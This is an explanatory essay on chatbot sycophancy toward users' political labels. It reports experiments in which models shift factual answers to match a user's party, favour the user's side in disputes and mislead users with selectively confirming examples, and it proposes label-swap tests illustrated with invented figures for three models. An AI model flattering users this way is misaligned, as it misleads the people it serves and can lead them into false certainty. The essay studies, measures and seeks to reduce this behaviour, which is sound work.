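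They tested this idea on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people think of something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. Over three rounds, participants told GPT-5.1 their current hypothesis, rated their confidence in it, and received another sequence. When the model behaved as usual, 5.9 percent found the rule, and confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale. When the model was told to choose sequences that fit both the rule and the participant's hypothesis, the results were similar (8.4 percent and 10 points). When participants saw random sequences of even numbers instead, 29.5 percent found the rule, and confidence fell by 57 points.

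Most people who saw random sequences still failed, so the main benefit was that they stopped trusting a wrong hypothesis. More of them also left before giving a final rating, which makes the 57-point figure less certain, though dropout would not easily explain so large a difference. The task was short and abstract, and people may respond differently when the subject is politics. But the experiment shows that a chatbot can mislead people without telling them anything false. The sequences that fitted both the rule and the participant's hypothesis were true examples of the rule, just as every coin on Nina's list had landed on the denial.

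Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations. Their simulated user started at .50 and updated perfectly on the assumption that the chatbot was impartial. In each of 100 rounds she stated an opinion, and a sycophantic chatbot replied with whatever supported it best, even if it had to make something up. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99 percent confident of something false. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, false certainty was more common than with an impartial chatbot. Limiting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. Making the users aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic didn't eliminate the problem either.

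A user who knows that a chatbot tends to agree with her can still take its disagreement seriously. The chatbot in the example, which mirrors her half the time, disagrees only when it is judging independently, so its disagreement is as informative as any independent adviser's. But if the chatbot mirrors her party's view and she doesn't share it, she can't tell whether it disagrees with her because of the research on jobs or because she said she was a Republican.

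## When a group label may change an answer, and how to test for misuse

Whether a group label may change an answer depends on what the user has asked. A chatbot that ignored everything users said about themselves could not adjust its answers to match their parties' views, but it would also give the same retirement advice to a 30-year-old and a 64-year-old.

### Uses of a label

Sometimes the label is one of the facts the answer depends on. Suppose a 64-year-old asks whether she can enroll in Medicare, the American health insurance program that most people join at 65. Her age largely determines the answer, and the model doesn't need to guess her views. Critics of statistical evidence and critics of profiling have no reason to object. Developers sometimes require this kind of adjustment. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users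 aged 13 to 17, because teenagers have different developmental needs from adults.

Disagreement starts when the label only makes the relevant fact more likely, as when a doctor considers a patient's ancestry when checking for sickle cell disease. Krauss's argument supports using the statistic, and Ross makes an exception for medicine. Jorgensen's conditions, if they applied outside the criminal law, would count against using it, because patients can't control their ancestry. On any of these views, a blood test is better than relying on ancestry.

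A label can also guide the level of an explanation. If the user says she is an economist, the model can skip the definition of labor demand and go straight to the estimates. The requirement of total evidence supports this, and the individualized-evidence accounts allow it as a provisional guess that she can correct. Ross could accept it too, since her training is something she has done herself. He would reject a simpler explanation for a user whose party or race the model associated with less education. Basu's broad complaint about treating people as subjects to be predicted might apply even to the flattering guess that the economist already knows the definition. The level of explanation may differ, but an economist and a novice should get the same estimates.

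A user who asks how conservative Republicans see a $15 minimum wage is asking about the group, so survey frequencies are the right evidence. Even strict critics of group statistics can accept this use. The answer may still be a caricature, since models tend to exaggerate partisan views. A sensible standard for such answers, from Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), is that each side should recognize and support the description of its own views.

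The positions differ most on advice that depends on the user's aims. Suppose a conservative Republican asks which candidate to support in her party's primary. Krauss and Rini would probably let the model take her party as a rough guide to her values. Woodard would doubt that it is one, and anyone who requires individualized evidence would want the model to ask her. Eidelson would give her party some weight, because she chose it, but less than anything she had said about her priorities. All of them could accept conditional advice, such as "If low taxes matter most to you, the first candidate is closer," but they disagree about whether the model may assume her priorities from her party.

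The remaining use of a group label is to decide whether to endorse a contested claim. If the user asks whether a $15 minimum wage would eliminate a million jobs, her party should not change the answer, because she is about equally likely to belong to it whether or not the claim is true (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The long dispute about whether a group frequency can justify a belief about one member doesn't matter here, because this frequency is evidence about her opinion, not about jobs. Speaker-relative subjectivism is the only position that would let her opinion settle anything, and it covers only moral claims.

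Writing out the reason for the change often helps. "You can't enroll yet because you are 64" makes sense, but "The increase would eliminate a million jobs because you are a Republican" doesn't. A model that changed its answer for the second reason would have to omit it or give a false one.

### Isolating the improper use

The basic test is a *label swap*, which changes the user's party but keeps the question, the options and any reasons she gives the same. The test also needs a version with no label, since a model could treat Republicans and Democrats alike but differently from everyone else. It also needs a label with no political content, because any introduction might change the answers. Törnberg and Schimmel included one that introduced the user as a university researcher auditing AI systems. With that introduction, each model's share of answers closer to Democrats stayed within 5 percentage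 points of its share with no introduction, so the large shift for the Republican was a response to her politics.

A tester should try several labels from each side. Fu and colleagues found that six of their 13 models moved less for Faith and Flag Conservatives, the group furthest to the right, than for Committed Conservatives, by between 1.2 and 4 points on a 20-point scale. Some models seemed to analyze the more extreme description instead of trying to please a reader who fit it. A test that used only that label would have understated how much the six models move in response to a conservative label.

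Swapping the label shows whether it changes the answer, but not whether the model is unusually sensitive to labels or equally sensitive to anything the user says. A second test therefore compares the label with an opinion stated without reasons and with an argument. Each needs its own prompt, unlike in Fu and colleagues' experiment, where users argued for the opinions they stated. The test should include both an argument the model has surely taken into account already and one that contains new information. A good model should respond to the new information but barely to the familiar argument.

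The position of each signal in the prompt could also matter. Fu and colleagues put the group description in the system prompt, where developers give a model its standing instructions, and the opinion in the user's message. When they switched the positions for two models, both signals still had significant effects. Other models may be more sensitive to placement, so a tester should vary it.

In the third test, the label and the user's stated opinion conflict. For example, a Republican says she doubts that the increase would eliminate a million jobs. If the model moves toward her party's usual view, it has given a prediction of her opinion more weight than what she said. The tester has to check that her statement argues against her party's view. Fu and colleagues' version of the test was weak on this point.

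### Three models take the tests

Suppose a tester asks three models how likely they think it is, as a percentage, that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate at least a million jobs. The numbers are invented, and each is an average over many repetitions. The new employment figures are twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| What the user adds | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
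| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| "I am a conservative Republican" | 51 | 68 | 50 |
| "I am a progressive Democrat" | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| "I think it would", with no label | 54 | 56 | 50 |
| A familiar argument that it would | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| New employment figures suggesting that it would | 67 | 66 | 51 |
| "I am a conservative Republican, and I don't think it would" | 40 | 61 | 50 |

Model A passes. Its two-point gap between the parties is negligible if its answers to an identical prompt vary by as much. It gives a stated opinion a little weight, which is defensible if people's opinions respond slightly to the facts, and its answer correctly rises to 67 when it is given the new figures. The drop to 40 for the dissenting Republican follows exactly from the survey figures assumed earlier, so it is not an overreaction.

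Model B fails, with a 32-point gap between the parties. It also stays at 61 for the Republican who has just said she doesn't believe the claim. It responds almost perfectly to the employment figures, so testing only whether it follows evidence would not have revealed the problem.

Model C has no gap between the parties, so it would beat Model A on the label swap alone. But its answer moves only one point in response to figures that should move it 17. A developer who trained a model only to pass label swaps might end up with Model C. Any remedy that reduces sycophancy by making a model update less carries the same risk.

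The tester can also combine the swap with the new figures. If Model B doubles the odds for both users, it should then give about 81 to the Republican and 53 to the Democrat. The figures would count equally whoever reports them, and the whole gap would come from the label. Suppose another model gave both users 50 without the figures, but 67 to the Democrat and 55 to the Republican with them. That model would be giving the same evidence less weight when it comes from a Republican, which is much closer to testimonial injustice than anything Model B does.

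An average over many questions can hide failures. A model's answers might shift toward Republican views on taxes and away from them on immigration, and the two shifts could cancel out. The results for individual questions therefore matter, and so do refusals, which produce no number to average. If a model gives every user a survey of the arguments without a verdict, the tester can compare which arguments each user received and how much space each side got.

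### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly sets out how the company's models should behave. In March 2026, OpenAI described it as partly a target, not a claim that the models already behave that way. The February 2025 version ranks its default rules by how easily a user can change them. Context or a user's history can override a *guideline* without any request, but only an explicit instruction can override a *user-level* default. thezvi's summary of that version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't be sycophantic" as user-level rules.

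Under this ranking, the model can write the conservative case for a user who asks for it, because the request explicitly sets objectivity aside. A user who only mentions that she is a conservative has given the model context, which isn't enough to override a user-level rule. Changing the answer only because of her identity would therefore break the rule, although the rule doesn't mention labels. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions up to August 18, 2026, when the company clarified how models should handle false premises and added guidance about teenagers. They mention no change about political labels.

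OpenAI also tests for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, each written in five versions from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". A model grades the replies for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying her slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
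- refusing to answer without good reason

Under the standard, a model may match a user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts must stay neutral. This is close to the distinction between changing how a model explains something and changing what it endorses.

But the test varies the slant of the question, not the identity of the person asking. In one version about the Mexican border, the user asks what role it plays in security and the economy. In another, the user asks why the military isn't stopping an invasion, and a good answer has to address the word "invasion". A label swap avoids this problem. The two methods can also give different impressions of the same model. OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity the most, whereas in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment GPT-5's answers shifted much more for a self-described conservative.

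OpenAI estimates that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT responses shows signs of political bias. The estimate covers all responses, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so it is consistent with the label experiments and provides little evidence about how ChatGPT responds when a Republican asks about wages. The grading method would be easy to extend, and Fu and colleagues have already adapted it to score replies to users described only by their group.

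Anthropic asks its Claude models to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to present several perspectives where there is no consensus on the facts or the morals. It has also trained them to answer so that nobody could identify them as conservative or liberal. A model that always did this would give no political verdict for a user's group label to shift. To measure even-handedness, Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as requests for essays defending each party's health policy. A grader checked whether the two replies were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 66 percent.

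These pairs mostly ask for different content, so they also don't test the case where only the label changes. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still tell each party's members they are right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the six models whose answers moved toward the Republican in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. The two results are compatible, partly because survey questions force a choice that Claude would normally avoid, and partly because Anthropic ran its test with the standing instructions from its own app. Anthropic says these instructions can appreciably change the results.

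### Telling a model to disregard what it knows

The simplest remedy is an instruction to ignore the label. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since retired from ChatGPT. They took 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts. They also asked each question without race and gender, and compared the answers to measure how much those details changed the decision.

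They measured answers as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". On this scale, a difference of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.8, enough to turn a probability of .50 into .79. The table gives the average distance from the answer the model gave when it had no information about the person's race or gender.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
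| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only from a version with them removed | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from those they gave when they didn't know the person's group. Most of the instructions did reduce the differences between racial and gender groups, and the last one removed any significant difference. Comparing only the labeled versions would show the smaller differences but miss the shift in the answers, so a label-swap test should also include a version without a label.

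Other attempts work on the model itself. Fu and colleagues found that giving a model its own political persona hardly changed how far users could sway it in the five models they tested. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) intervene on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, to keep its answer the same when only the incentives change. They report significant improvements on a sycophancy benchmark and the same mechanism in three model families. Such interventions require access to the model's internals, which outside businesses usually lack for commercial systems.

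### Hiding the label while the model answers

A more reliable method is to keep the information from the model. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool for sending prompts to a fresh copy of the model, which had no memory of the conversation. The model could remove the person's race and gender, see what the copy decided, and then reply. When told to ignore the information or to answer as if they didn't know it, models used the tool in only 8 to 35 percent of cases, and their redactions were poor. Qwen left gendered pronouns in most of its prompts. When the researchers wrote correct redactions and gave the models the copy's answer, both models mostly adopted it, and neither significantly favored any group.

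The same method worked less well for disputes involving the user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as two roommates arguing about dishes, each with both people's full accounts. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one was called "my side" or "their side." Both models strongly favored the user's side. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favor the other person. When the models saw the decision of a copy that knew the two people only by random letters, the bias shrank but remained significant. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's decision 83 percent of the time when that decision favored the user and 76 percent when it didn't.

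Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That is a strong claim to base on a seven-point gap, because the models could still see which side was the user's, and whatever biased their original answers could also have affected how they treated the copy's decision. In practice, if the copy's answer is the fair one, the system shouldn't let a model that can see the label overrule it.

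Blinding requires at least one extra call to the model, which adds expense and delay. It also depends on removing the right things, and Christian and Mazor note that fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact about someone. They hid a third person's race and gender or the user's side in a dispute, so nobody yet knows how well the method works for a user's politics. Deleting "I am a conservative Republican" is easy, but replacing "illegal immigrants" in a question about immigration is harder because it may change what the user is asking.

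For the user who works in a diner, the redacted prompt should leave out her party but keep her question and her remarks about rents and wages. The answer to that prompt would determine what the model tells her about jobs. A second step could restore her party to help the model choose examples or decide what to explain, but the label might then change the conclusions again. A developer could test for this by swapping the party in the second step and comparing the conclusions. If she had asked how Republicans see the issue, or which candidate to support in her party's primary, her party would have to stay in the prompt from the start.
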